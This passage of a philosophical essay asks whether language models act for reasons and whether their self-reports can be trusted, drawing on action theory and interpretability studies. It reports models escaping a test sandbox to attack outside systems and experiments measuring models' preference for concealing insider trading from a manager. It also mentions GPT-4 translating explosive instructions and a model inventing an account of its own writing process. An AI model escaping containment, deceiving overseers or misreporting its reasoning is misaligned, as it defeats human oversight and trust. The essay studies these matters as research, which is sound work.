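Someone alienated from a motive can still act on it. An addict injects heroin for a reason, even if he wishes he didn't. So alienation is a problem for theories of full-blooded action, but it doesn't show that a mechanism must have one of these special states to act for a reason at all.

### Hornsby's objection to adding states

Hornsby thinks Velleman and Bratman should abandon the standard story of action rather than try to repair it. The story leaves agents out, and she denies that adding more mental states could bring them back. If it is merely something that happens in a person when one desire causes a movement, the same is true when another desire causes it.

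She also notices that Velleman answers only part of the question he took from Thomas Nagel, who could not see how anyone could be active in a world made up of events. Nagel's puzzle concerns all agency, including the addict's. Yet Velleman thinks the standard story is adequate for the addict's behaviour, even though he has complained that nobody does anything in it. If the standard story is enough for the addict to act, then causation by events already suffices for some agency, and Velleman's extra desire explains only what makes an action full-blooded.

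A reductionist can reply that adding a part can change what a mechanism does, even if the part is made of the same material as the rest. A governor on a steam engine is just more metal, but an engine with a governor regulates its own speed. So Hornsby has to show that no organization of events and states could amount to someone's acting, not just that Velleman's desire is one more state. She gives several reasons for thinking this.

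One objection concerns people who act by not moving. A woman decides not to take a chocolate and keeps her arm still. She does this intentionally, although there need not be any event that is her doing it. Hornsby also imagines someone who spoils a show to take revenge on its producer, either by putting a sleeping tablet in the leading performer's drink or by staying at home. "Because she wanted revenge" explains what she did in the same way in both cases, so Hornsby concludes that we are not explaining why a bodily movement occurred. This is a good objection to defining every action as a movement. However, a functional definition can describe the agent's role as controlling *whether* something happens. The desire for revenge then makes a difference in both cases, since without it the show would have gone ahead as planned.

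Hornsby also argues that agents cause the results of their actions, rather than the actions themselves. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, but she doesn't cause her slamming on the brakes. The agent is therefore not an extra item at the start of the chain of events leading to her action. Bianchi (2024), in *Causers, Causes, and Doers*, notes that this kind of view seems to make doing an action the same as causing its result, and to make any two actions with the same result identical. Even if defenders of the view can deal with these consequences, the driver's causing the car to stop might still consist in events.

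In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby imagines Jane, who receives a detailed scientific account of the nerve impulses that make an arm rise, with no mention of the person whose arm it is. Hornsby thinks Jane could not find anyone raising his arm in this account. That is probably true, but someone who knew only the positions and speeds of the molecules in a pond might not notice that the pond was freezing. Jane lacks a description of what the whole system does, which Kim's first step provides.

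Hornsby adds that nothing inside the skull can move the arm for a reason. A reductionist can agree, because the person moves the arm. Similarly, a clock keeps time because of its pendulum, but the pendulum doesn't keep time by itself. Wallace quotes Velleman as saying that a person may be an agent because there is "an action-initiating system within him". Wallace complains that reductionists tend to explain how this system works without explaining how having it makes someone an agent.

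In Hornsby's own account of raising an arm intentionally, a woman tries to raise her arm and so exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and the arm rises because she tries. If a neuroscientist raises the arm for her, he pre-empts the exercise of her capacity, so she doesn't raise it. Hornsby admits that this account is circular but says it can still be instructive. It identifies something missing from Velleman's description of the agent's role, because a desire to act in accordance with reasons is no use to someone who has no capacity to move. But it doesn't show that exercising the capacity is anything more than events.

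### Whether lower-level causes exclude the agent

Suppose that you reach for a cup and pick it up. Himmelreich points out that three things might seem to have caused the cup to be in your hand: you, your intention, and the firing of neurons in your motor cortex. But if the neurons were enough, it is hard to see what was left for you to do. This is the exclusion problem:

1. The firing of certain neurons was sufficient for the hand's movement.
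2. The agent is distinct from the firing of those neurons.
3. An effect does not have two distinct sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, as when two assassins' bullets strike at the same moment.
4. So the agent did not cause the hand's movement.

Philosophers of mind usually present this as a threat to intentions rather than to agents. Himmelreich shows that the complaint about the missing agent has the same structure one level higher. It assumes that agents are distinct from their mental states and that the two can't both cause the result of an action. The two arguments may rely on the same principle, but they tend to run in opposite directions. In the philosophy of mind, people start with neurons and conclude that intentions cause nothing. On Himmelreich's reading, Hornsby starts with the fact that agents cause things and concludes that an account in which mental states are the causes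 must be wrong.

One solution is that agents and mental states are causes in different senses. Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but the electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it is why pressing the button produces a ring. An agent might similarly be responsible for how her reasons lead to action, while a particular desire triggers the movement. Himmelreich observes that this slightly weakens the agent-causal view, since agents would no longer cause things in the way that events do.

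Another response is to reject the exclusion principle, which Himmelreich thinks has received too little attention in the debate about agents. Karen Bennett argues that the principle doesn't apply to causes at different levels. Two bullets striking at once is a coincidence, and we wouldn't expect such a coincidence every time someone moves. But an intention and the neurons that realize it don't occur together by luck, so both can be sufficient causes of the movement.

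Kim's method lets us keep the principle in the case of intentions. If having an intention on a given occasion just is being in a certain neural state, there is only one cause, which we describe in two ways. This is harder to say about agents, because a person is not a state or an event. Wallace, drawing on Franklin and Christine Korsgaard, turns this into a dilemma. If an agent's exercise of her abilities is nothing more than what certain mental states do, she can contribute only by being identical to those states or by adding something to them. She is not identical to them, and if she adds something, the reduction is false.

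Wallace answers that two things can be neither identical nor wholly distinct. A ballet is not identical to its dancers' movements, but it is not separate from them either. The movements *ground* the ballet, meaning that it exists because of them. In the same way, he argues, mental events ground the exercise of agency, which partly grounds the agent. Grounding runs in only one direction, whereas saying merely that "she did it" and "her policy did it" are equivalent leaves open which explains the other. Wallace thinks that Velleman, Frankfurt and others who look for a proxy leave this open.

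Those who regard agents as fundamental don't need to explain how agents get their causal powers from anything else, but they do have to accept that something between the smallest particles and the whole universe is fundamental. Sara Bernstein has argued that views of this kind are well suited to treating ordinary things as real. Wallace finds the idea that he is fundamental incredible. He calls his own view reductive because it explains agents in terms of something more basic, although it doesn't identify them with anything. Kim would probably resist that label, because he thought that positions between reduction and dualism threatened to collapse into one or the other.

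Wallace's comparison with a ballet helps with the exclusion problem. If a ballet moves an audience to tears, nobody thinks that only the dancers' movements caused the tears. This suggests that the exclusion principle should apply only to wholly distinct causes, in which case an agent can also cause an action that neurons cause.

Himmelreich also tries to show that the agent can be a better candidate for the cause than her mental states are. He borrows a definition from Christian List and Peter Menzies:

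*F makes a difference to G if and only if (i) G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, and (ii) G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.*

Suppose that if the neurons that realized your intention had not fired, others would have realized the same intention, and you would still have picked up the cup. Those particular neurons then fail condition (ii), while the intention may satisfy both conditions. This is a good reason to regard the intention as a cause, rather than as something that accompanies the neurons but has no effect.

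The step from intentions to agents is less convincing. Himmelreich suggests that the agent might make a difference to the result when a particular mental state does not. But you may have sat next to the cup for an hour before you reached for it. If you hadn't intended to pick it up, you would still have been there but left it alone, so your presence fails condition (i). Himmelreich therefore takes the cause to be the agent at the time of acting, and treats agents as bundles of properties that include their mental states. But then the acting, or some mental state in the bundle, seems to have made the difference. He calls these suggestions speculative.

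### What a mechanism would have to do

These arguments yield a description of the agent's role that applies to nerve cells and to a language model's computation alike. Most philosophers who explain action through its causes would expect the mechanism that plays this role to:

1. represent a goal and the circumstances that bear on it;
2. produce an act, or hold one back, because of what it represents, so that a relevantly different goal or situation would lead to a different act;
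3. control how an act unfolds, if it takes time, by correcting it along the way;
4. do all this through parts that are not themselves agents.

Other proposed requirements are disputed:

5. *It must review competing motives and add force to one of them.* Velleman requires this only for full-blooded action. Frankfurt's spider and Steward's foot-jigglers apparently act without it.
6. *It must include a special state that represents the agent's own point of view.* Velleman, Frankfurt and Bratman propose different states, while Hornsby and Wallace think the search for one is a mistake.
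7. *It must be sensitive to the rest of the system's attitudes.* Wallace requires this of anyone who is fully the agent of an act, but the father who runs after his child suggests that sensitivity to the relevant facts may be enough.
8. *It must belong to a single, lasting agent.* Hornsby thinks of agents as human beings who exercise bodily capacities, and Bratman emphasizes ties between a person's attitudes at different times. A spider seems to need no such ties in order to cross a table.
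9. *The agent must have feelings.* If so, and if Kim is right that nobody can define feelings by their causal role, then a functional reduction of agency would be incomplete.
10. *The agent must be a fundamental cause of the act.* Chisholm required this for responsible acts. No mechanism made up only of events and states could meet this requirement, however well it met the others.

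## Whether a language model acts for reasons

The role requirements apply to a whole system, and "the language model" could refer to several systems. When the user reads "I chose it because of your meeting", "I" might refer to the stored weights, the computation in her conversation, the assistant character whose lines the model writes, or the model together with its tools and memory. These candidates have different internal states, so they could act for different reasons.

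### Which system is the agent

The weights don't change when the user mentions her meeting, so they can't represent it. They can only produce general tendencies, such as treating meeting times as relevant to flights. If the weights are the agent, the agent's reason can't be "because of your meeting", although it might be "because people like to be on time".

A running conversation has activations as well as weights. The activations can represent noon, 10:40 and the relation between them, so her meeting could be a reason for an agent identified with the conversation. But that agent exists only as long as the conversation does, so nothing she told the assistant last week could be a reason for it unless the software supplies that information again.

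Suppose next that the developer's instructions describe a cheerful travel assistant who loves bargains. This character's reasons are whatever best fits the text, much as Sherlock Holmes's reasons are whatever best fits the stories. The character could have a reason that doesn't correspond to any state of the computer, so a reader could interpret the character correctly and still be wrong about what produced the booking.

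The whole system also includes things outside the model. A saved note that the user hates early mornings, or a line of code that rejects fares above her limit, could help explain why this larger agent booked one flight rather than another.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that any version of a language model system is a normal agent. They require an agent to be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a session, be recognizable across sessions, and not contradict itself. When a model answers a single request, there is only one exchange to judge by, and it is hard to tell where the agent ends and the user's prompt begins. Giving the model earlier messages makes its replies more consistent, but whoever shortens or edits that record can erase a decision. A memory store raises new questions, since two agents might run on one model and share half their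 memories. Tools at least leave a log of what the system did, though the same instruction may lead to a different command next time.

These problems are serious for anyone who wants to hold a system on Friday to a promise it made on Monday, but they matter less for a booking that takes a few seconds. The best candidate for the agent that books the flight seems to be the model as it runs in this conversation, together with the booking tool, because that system can both represent the time of the meeting and buy the ticket.

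In longer tasks, the software surrounding a model may contribute more to what it does. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, in an event known as the Hugging Face incident. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the task prompt set the objective, while the surrounding software kept calling the model, returned the results of its commands and stored its progress. If the persistence in pursuing the objective disappears without that software, it belonged to the whole system and not to the model.

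### Keshet's case against

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no system of this kind is morally responsible for its output:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent with these capacities has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
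4. Language models have neither capacity.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here means aboutness. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog, and it means something to you. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic and the reading's aboutness derived.

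Like Chisholm's argument, this one concerns responsibility, so its conclusion could be true even if models act for reasons. But in supporting the fourth step, Keshet also denies that reasons guide a model's outputs. He relies on three claims about how models work.

He claims first that sampling isn't choosing. When the software draws a token at random, the result could have been different, but randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result. This is correct, but a functionalist, who identifies mental states by their causal roles, would look for any choice in the computation before the draw. If that computation gives the 10:40 flight a probability of 98%, whatever favoured that flight happened before the draw. Developers can also remove the draw by always taking the highest-scoring token.

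In an experiment by Shkolnikov, two models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about how many entries of some kind it contained. Where the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about one sampled answer in five was false. Some of these false answers occurred even though the model had scored the true one higher, so they resulted from the random draw and don't show which answer the model favoured.

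Keshet therefore needs to show that the scoring involves no choice either. He says the scoring reflects statistical regularities in language, because training rewards the model for predicting text. But this describes what training selects for, not how the trained model computes the scores. Comparing the arrival time with the time of the meeting may help the model predict how a competent travel agent's message continues. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the first stage but not of later stages in which developers reward outputs the model has sampled.

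He makes the same objection to models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one. The selection depends on likelihood, agreement among the answers or an external score, and in his view the model never recognizes one consideration as a better reason than another. That may be true of some systems. But if a model writes that the 13:10 flight lands too late, and this sentence leads it to book the other flight, the sentence does at least part of what deliberation does. Someone would have to check whether the sentence affected the booking.

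Keshet's second claim is that a model's intentionality is only derived. He draws on John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. Some models also process images and sound, but Keshet cites evidence that text often dominates in these models and that their connection to the images and sound is weak.

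A functionalist can reply that an internal state is about the hour of the meeting if it varies with that hour and the rest of the system uses it to stand for that hour. A thermometer's reading varies with the temperature, but nothing in the thermometer uses it, so it meets only the first condition. In a model that compares the meeting time with the arrival times, a state could meet both, whether or not anyone interprets it. But a thermostat uses its reading to switch on the heating, so functionalists must either accept that this reading is also about the temperature to a small degree or add a further condition.

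Keshet answers that producing the same outputs as a person doesn't make a system's states meaningful *for it*. But functionalism is also about what happens between input and output. A functionalist would distinguish the model that compares times from the one that takes the first flight listed, even if their outputs were identical. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so he needs to say which physical feature a brain has and a model lacks. If "meaningful for the system" means that the system uses the state to pursue a goal, a model's states might qualify. If it means that the system feels something, the argument depends on a claim about consciousness that he doesn't defend.

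His third claim is that models don't own their outputs as commitments. Someone who makes a promise can later recognize that she has broken it. A model may write that people should keep promises and elsewhere justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

Ownership could also be functional. Suppose the user writes that her meeting has moved to six, and the model replies that it booked the early flight to get her there by noon and offers to change it. The earlier booking then shapes what the model does next, and the model revises it when its purpose no longer applies. Without stored memory, a model cannot do this across separate conversations, so Keshet's example is stronger evidence against treating the weights as an agent than against treating a single conversation as one. But Perrier and Bennett note that small changes in wording can reverse what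 a model does even within a conversation, which supports Keshet. How well a model keeps its commitments seems to be a matter of degree and to vary between systems.

Keshet accepts that a free agent's actions may have causes, as long as the agent responds to reasons. He therefore cannot establish his fourth step just by observing that a model is a mechanism. He says that statistical correlations govern its behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control", but a mechanism that learned from correlations might still respond to reasons. The test of moving the meeting to the evening would be better evidence of whether it does than a description of how training works. His doubts about commitment may well be enough to deny that models deserve blame, but they don't show that the meeting wasn't the model's reason for choosing the flight.

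### A test for what an action is for

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal criterion that applies to people and machines alike. In its simplest form:

*An agent intended to cause outcome o by action a if guaranteeing that some other action would also cause o would make that other action just as good for the agent.*

Their example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

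The full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose the agent follows policy *π*. It intentionally causes the outcomes *Y* in situations *W* if some alternative policy *π′* satisfies

*E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π]*

and no smaller set of outcomes or situations would do. *U* is how good things are by the agent's own standards, and *E* is its expected value given the agent's own beliefs.

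In the flight example, suppose arriving in time for the meeting is worth 200, the 10:40 flight costs 180 and the 13:10 flight costs 120. The meeting is equally likely to be at noon or at 18:00. The model follows the policy in the first row.

| Policy | Noon meeting | Evening meeting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early flight for a noon meeting, otherwise the cheaper one | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Always the cheaper flight | −120 | 80 | −20 |
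| Always the cheaper flight, with punctual arrival guaranteed for a noon meeting | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Always booking the cheaper flight averages −20, against 50 for the model's policy. Guaranteeing punctual arrival for noon meetings would raise the cheaper flight's average to 80, so the inequality holds, and the model books the early flight in order to get her there on time. *W* must be as small as possible, so it excludes evening meetings, for which she would be punctual on either flight. Suppose the early flight also serves breakfast, which counts for nothing in *U*. Guaranteeing breakfast on the cheaper flight would leave its average at −20, so breakfast is a side effect.

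Nobody knows what *U* is for a real model, if it has one. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of their definition, under which a system intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. An investigator could tell the model that the meeting won't start until the user arrives. If the model then switches to the cheaper flight, it had chosen the early flight to get the user there on time. A model that takes the first flight listed would not switch, and neither would one that books the earliest flight whenever someone mentions a meeting. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what is best by its own standards, however its situation changes, and that prefers one policy to another only when it is strictly better.

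They apply the behavioural version to a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ran past it to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its usual behaviour. Programs trained with coins in many places changed course, which is evidence that they were trying to get the coin.

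Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that the first reply was meant to get help to the user. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple". Ward and colleagues argue that because GPT-4 adapts to so many tasks, it is close enough to the ideal system in their proof for the behavioural test to apply.

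This is probably the best case for saying that a language model acts for reasons, but one reported result shows how easily the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence may have done more than guarantee the outcome. GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the user named it, or the name may have made harmlessness count for more.

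The definition also has trouble with deviant causal chains. The paper discusses Louis, who wants to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. According to the paper, Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. But suppose he had recognized his uncle just before his nerves made him swerve. By his own standards, braking would then have been just as good if his uncle were certain to die anyway, so the definition counts the death as intended. One could object that the swerve was not a decision, but the definition can't establish that, because it assumes that the agent has made a decision and identifies only what the decision was for.

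Backup reasons cause a different problem. Davidson's poisoner may act from pity although self-interest would have led him to do the same. He would still act if Charles's pain were guaranteed to end, or if Charles were guaranteed to be out of the way, but not if both were guaranteed. The definition therefore counts both outcomes as intended, even if self-interest played no part in what he did. Distinguishing the reason he acted on from the backup requires evidence about what happened inside him.

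### Objectives supplied from outside

Shkolnikov accepts that a reason must help cause an act but doubts that this is enough for agency. He defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. He compares the difference between having such an objective and only appearing to have one to Davidson's distinction between a reason that would justify an act and the reason that caused it.

He begins with a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the program selects silence because of its effect on anyone.

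To see whether language models differ from this program, Shkolnikov adapted an earlier test in which a fictional trading system called Alpha receives secret news of a merger and trades on it. A manager, Amy, then asks whether it had secret information. He compared the scores that two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, gave to the truthful and false answers, so random sampling couldn't affect the result.

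When there was nothing to gain either way, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher if Amy didn't already know the truth, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So whether the answer could mislead her made a difference, unlike in the coin program. The effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 and 1).

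He then told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximize returns. In Gemma, concealment rose by 12 points when it protected the gains, but it also rose by 3 points when it forfeited them. In Qwen, it rose by 9 and 4 points. A system pursuing returns should have concealed less when concealment reduced them. The instruction evidently affected the answers without making the models consistently pursue returns. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably pass his checks that they had understood the payoffs.

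In a further experiment, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. The score shifted their answers by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, while Alpha's gains shifted them by about 1 and 3. This result is also exploratory, but it suggests that an objective given to the character can compete with one given to the model.

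Finally, he compared giving the models an objective and a motive for concealment with telling them outright to conceal the source. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the objective and motive were not equivalent to it. He concludes more broadly that training, the prompt and the surrounding software already explain what a model does, so its behaviour gives us no reason to attribute an objective of its own to it. He knows of no experiment that has shown a model to have one.

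He is right that behaviour alone can't show where an objective came from. But Davidson required only that the agent's reason cause the act, not that the reason originate with the agent, and people's aims have outside causes too. For example, a courier might take the motorway in order to deliver a parcel by noon. Her aim explains her choice of route, even though she has that aim because her employer told her to deliver by then.

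Doubt is more justified when the outside signal specifies everything the system does. Shkolnikov mentions someone who reads out a misleading script. The script explains every word, so the reader need not want to mislead anyone. But suppose the courier hears of an accident and finds another road. Her employer said nothing about the accident, so something in her must preserve the aim and connect it with the news. If a booking tool reports that the 10:40 flight is full and the model finds another that lands before noon, we have a similar reason to look for a state that preserves the user's aim. The user's request is still part of the explanation, but it explains the new booking only in combination with such a state.

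One might object that the model pursues the user's objective but has none of its own. This objection requires more than acting for a reason, perhaps an aim that persists when the prompt changes. It can't require an aim with no outside source, because Shkolnikov says that bacteria and Venus flytraps have biological objectives, which they got from natural selection. To show that a model has a lasting aim of its own, investigators would have to remove or reverse the instructions, find out what the model still pursues, and identify the internal state responsible.

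### Grades of agency

Perrier and Bennett note that many functionalist, cognitive and legal accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. Several accounts that seem to conflict about language models in fact ask for different grades of agency:

1. The system changes what it does when someone guarantees an outcome. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this includes a very broad range of systems.
2. The system adapts across many kinds of situations in a way that serves some goal well. They argue that GPT-4 approximately does so.
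3. An objective belonging to the system organizes its behaviour. Shkolnikov requires this, and thinks nobody has shown it for a language model.
4. The system takes its actions as its own and can answer for them. Keshet requires this for moral responsibility.

These grades can't be ranked in a single order, because a Venus flytrap may have the third without much of the second, and a model that books flights, writes programs and translates letters may have the second but not the third. Asking how much agency a model has is therefore unhelpful unless we say in what respect.

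Acting for a reason on one occasion seems to require more than the first grade, because the change in behaviour must come from a state that represents the relevant goal or fact. It does not seem to require the fourth, or lasting objectives of the system's own. The courier would still have had a reason for taking the motorway even if she forgot about the parcel the next day.

### Planning a rhyme

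Researchers can change a model's internal state to test whether that state guides what the model does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this while its model Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing rhyming couplets, to learn whether it chose a rhyme only at the end of the second line or earlier.

Researchers used a second network to break a language model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular word or idea. In one poem, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of the rhyme had helped activate them.

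The researchers then suppressed the features for the planned words and activated one for "green". The model wrote a different line, with wording that led up to "green". When they tried this with "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, 70% of the time the line ended in the word they had inserted. In the "rabbit" poem, the line break was the only position they tried where the change worked. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their method missed some of the plans.

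In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. So the activations at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme.

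To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, this had little or no effect. Copying the activations at the last word of the first line usually did switch the rhyme, so those models apparently kept using the activations at that word.

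Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which are parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Changing only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while changing randomly chosen heads never did. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, so the percentages are uncertain. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the copied state might influence the output only because they inserted it artificially.

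*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in open models that parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But according to Ma and Rui, that study found that most open models, up to 30 billion parameters, also rely on the last word of the line rather than the line break. Only some language models, therefore, seem to plan at the line break.

The rhyme studies provide evidence about the first four role requirements. The model represents the planned word before writing it, so this representation can serve as a goal in a modest sense. Replacing it leads to a different line, and in Claude the words before the ending change to suit the new one, which is how an aim controls an act as it unfolds. The attention heads that Ma and Rui identified are not agents. The studies provide no evidence about whether the model has feelings, a lasting identity or a point of view.

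These results also show the difference between having a reason and acting on it in a machine. In several of the models that Ma and Rui studied, a probe could read the information at the line break, but that information had almost no effect on the rhyme. Similarly, finding a state that represents the noon meeting would not show that the model booked the early flight because of the meeting.

The same method could be applied to the flight example. An investigator could run the request once with the meeting at noon and once with it at six in the evening, then copy the activations that represent the meeting time from the evening run into the noon run, leaving the text unchanged. If the model then booked the cheaper flight, the meeting time would have been guiding its choice. The investigator could then change the represented arrival times to check whether the model was comparing them with the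 meeting time or just following a rule that a noon meeting means an early flight.

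## Explaining a report of agency by its causes

An investigator could copy activations from one run into another to show that the meeting time guided the booking. That would not show that the meeting time influenced the sentence "I chose it because of your meeting", because the model wrote that sentence through further computation, which may have had other causes.

Someone who asks whether to believe the sentence could have any of three claims in mind:

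- *Truth*: the meeting was the model's operative reason for the booking.
- *Causation*: the model's computation caused the sentence.
- *Tracking*: the sentence depends on the reason it cites, so the model would have written something different if it had booked the flight for a different reason.

The claim about causation holds for everything a model writes, so only truth and tracking are in dispute. A report can have either without the other. A fuel gauge stuck at half is correct whenever the tank is half full, and a gauge wired backwards depends on the fuel but is nearly always wrong. A model might compare the arrival times with the meeting time when it books, but mention the meeting afterwards only because it has learned to mention meetings whenever a user does. Its report would then be true but would not track its reason.

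### The debunking argument

Many people feel that the computation behind the sentence counts against its truth. We can set out their thought as an argument:

1. The model's weights, input and training fully explain why it wrote the sentence, and the explanation never mentions agency.
2. If we can fully explain a report without assuming that it is true, the report is no evidence that it is true.
3. So the sentence is no evidence that the model chose the flight for a reason, or that it chose at all.

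This is a debunking argument. Chalmers (2018) describes the general form in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. Such an argument starts from how people come to hold beliefs about some subject and concludes that those beliefs are unjustified or unreliable. For example, some philosophers argue that evolution explains our moral beliefs whether or not there are any moral facts, so we have no good grounds for those beliefs. Even if such an argument succeeds, the beliefs may still be true. A man who believes that his train leaves at six because he dreamt it has no evidence for his belief, but he may be right.

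The first premise is ambiguous, because an explanation can omit the word "reason" and still include the reason. Chalmers gives the example of a physicist who could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing particles and light, without using the word "table". This doesn't discredit your belief, because some of those particles make up the table. In his terms, the explanation is only *descriptively* independent of tables. It would threaten the belief only if it were independent in two further ways. The table would have to play no causal role in the processes described, and be neither a part of them nor made up of them.

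An engineer's explanation of the model's sentence might be a long list of activations, identified by layer and position. If one of them is the state that represented the noon meeting and led to the booking, the explanation includes the model's reason, described in different terms. If premise 1 means only that the explanation doesn't use the vocabulary of agency, it is true of every sentence a model writes, but premise 2 is false. If premise 1 means that the reason plays no part in producing the sentence, premise 2 is much more plausible. But establishing premise 1 in that sense requires tracing where the sentence came from, not just pointing out that the model is a computer.

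Even then, premise 2 is slightly too strong. We can fully explain a falling barometer by the drop in air pressure, without mentioning the storm that arrives an hour later. The barometer is still evidence of a storm, because the drop in pressure leads to both. Similarly, the user's mention of a meeting might lead a model both to book the early flight and to write "because of your meeting". The sentence would then be some evidence about the booking, even though neither caused the other. But this evidence would be fragile, because the user's message would still produce the same sentence if the model had simply booked the first flight on the list.

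### Realized, fundamental or absent

How far the debunking argument succeeds depends on what it would be for the model to act for a reason. Suppose first that a mechanism realizes this, so that the model's acting on the meeting consists in certain states producing the booking. The sentence reporting that reason then has a complete mechanical explanation, but it may also be good evidence that the model acted for that reason, depending on whether the sentence's causes include those states or reliably occur with them. The argument might therefore succeed against one sentence and fail against another by the same model.

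Suppose instead that agency requires fundamental agent causation, as Chisholm thought responsible action does. A model's weights, text and random numbers fully determine what it writes. It would have written the sentence without such a cause, so the sentence is no evidence of one. Chisholm could reject the first premise of the parallel argument about people, because he thought that earlier events don't fully explain what a responsible person does. On Lowe's view, the computer is a fundamental cause of everything it prints, even "I have no reasons", so the sentence still isn't evidence of fundamental causation. In either case the user loses very little, because she wanted to know whether her meeting mattered, not whether the fundamental cause was a substance or an event.

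The last possibility is that the system has no reasons at all. Its sentence is then false, and we have to explain it by other things, such as the wording of the request and the kinds of explanation people usually give. The debunking argument can't show that this is so, because its premises, read in the descriptive sense, would be just as true of a system that had reasons.

### Reports of consciousness

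Chalmers developed these distinctions for a parallel question about consciousness. People often say that consciousness is hard to explain in physical terms. He thinks that science can in principle explain this behaviour by mechanisms in the brain, and he calls the task of doing so the meta-problem of consciousness. If the explanation doesn't mention consciousness, a debunker will conclude that our beliefs about consciousness are unjustified. An illusionist goes further and says that consciousness, at least as we ordinarily conceive of it, doesn't exist.

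One of Chalmers's replies is that we are immediately acquainted with our own experience, and that this acquaintance justifies our beliefs about it, whatever caused them. That reply won't help with reasons for acting, because we can be acquainted with a motive without knowing whether it produced the act. Davidson's poisoner may feel his pity vividly and still be wrong that he acted on it.

In another respect, reports of reasons are easier to defend than reports of consciousness. Chalmers admits some discomfort that, if the structure of our brains explains what we say about consciousness and the same structure could have existed without it, then it seems lucky that what we say is right. He thinks the most promising answer is that consciousness realizes the processes behind the reports, and so causes the reports. With agency, the mechanism realizes the agency instead. If acting for a reason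 just is having states with the right causal role, then no system could have the whole structure and lack the reason. The report would then have no further fact to match by luck, unless acting for a reason also requires feeling something or being a fundamental cause.

*The Hard Problem Isn't Getting any Easier* (2021) argues against Chalmers that each of the main positions on consciousness can account for these reports, and that we cannot tell which account is correct. The dispute about what fundamentally causes things is similar, since Lowe and his opponents can both explain why the model wrote its sentence. The disagreement that matters to the user can be tested, because a model that compares arrival times and a model that takes the first flight listed behave differently when someone reorders the list.

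### Reports learned from people and from developers

The strong version of premise 1 would be true of a sentence the model learned to write without any connection to its reasons. This could happen in at least two ways.

The first is imitation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six lines of verse and listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. In the last, it said it had read the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing so, but a human poet might well have written this. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the most plausible explanation of the whole list is mimicry of how people describe their own writing.

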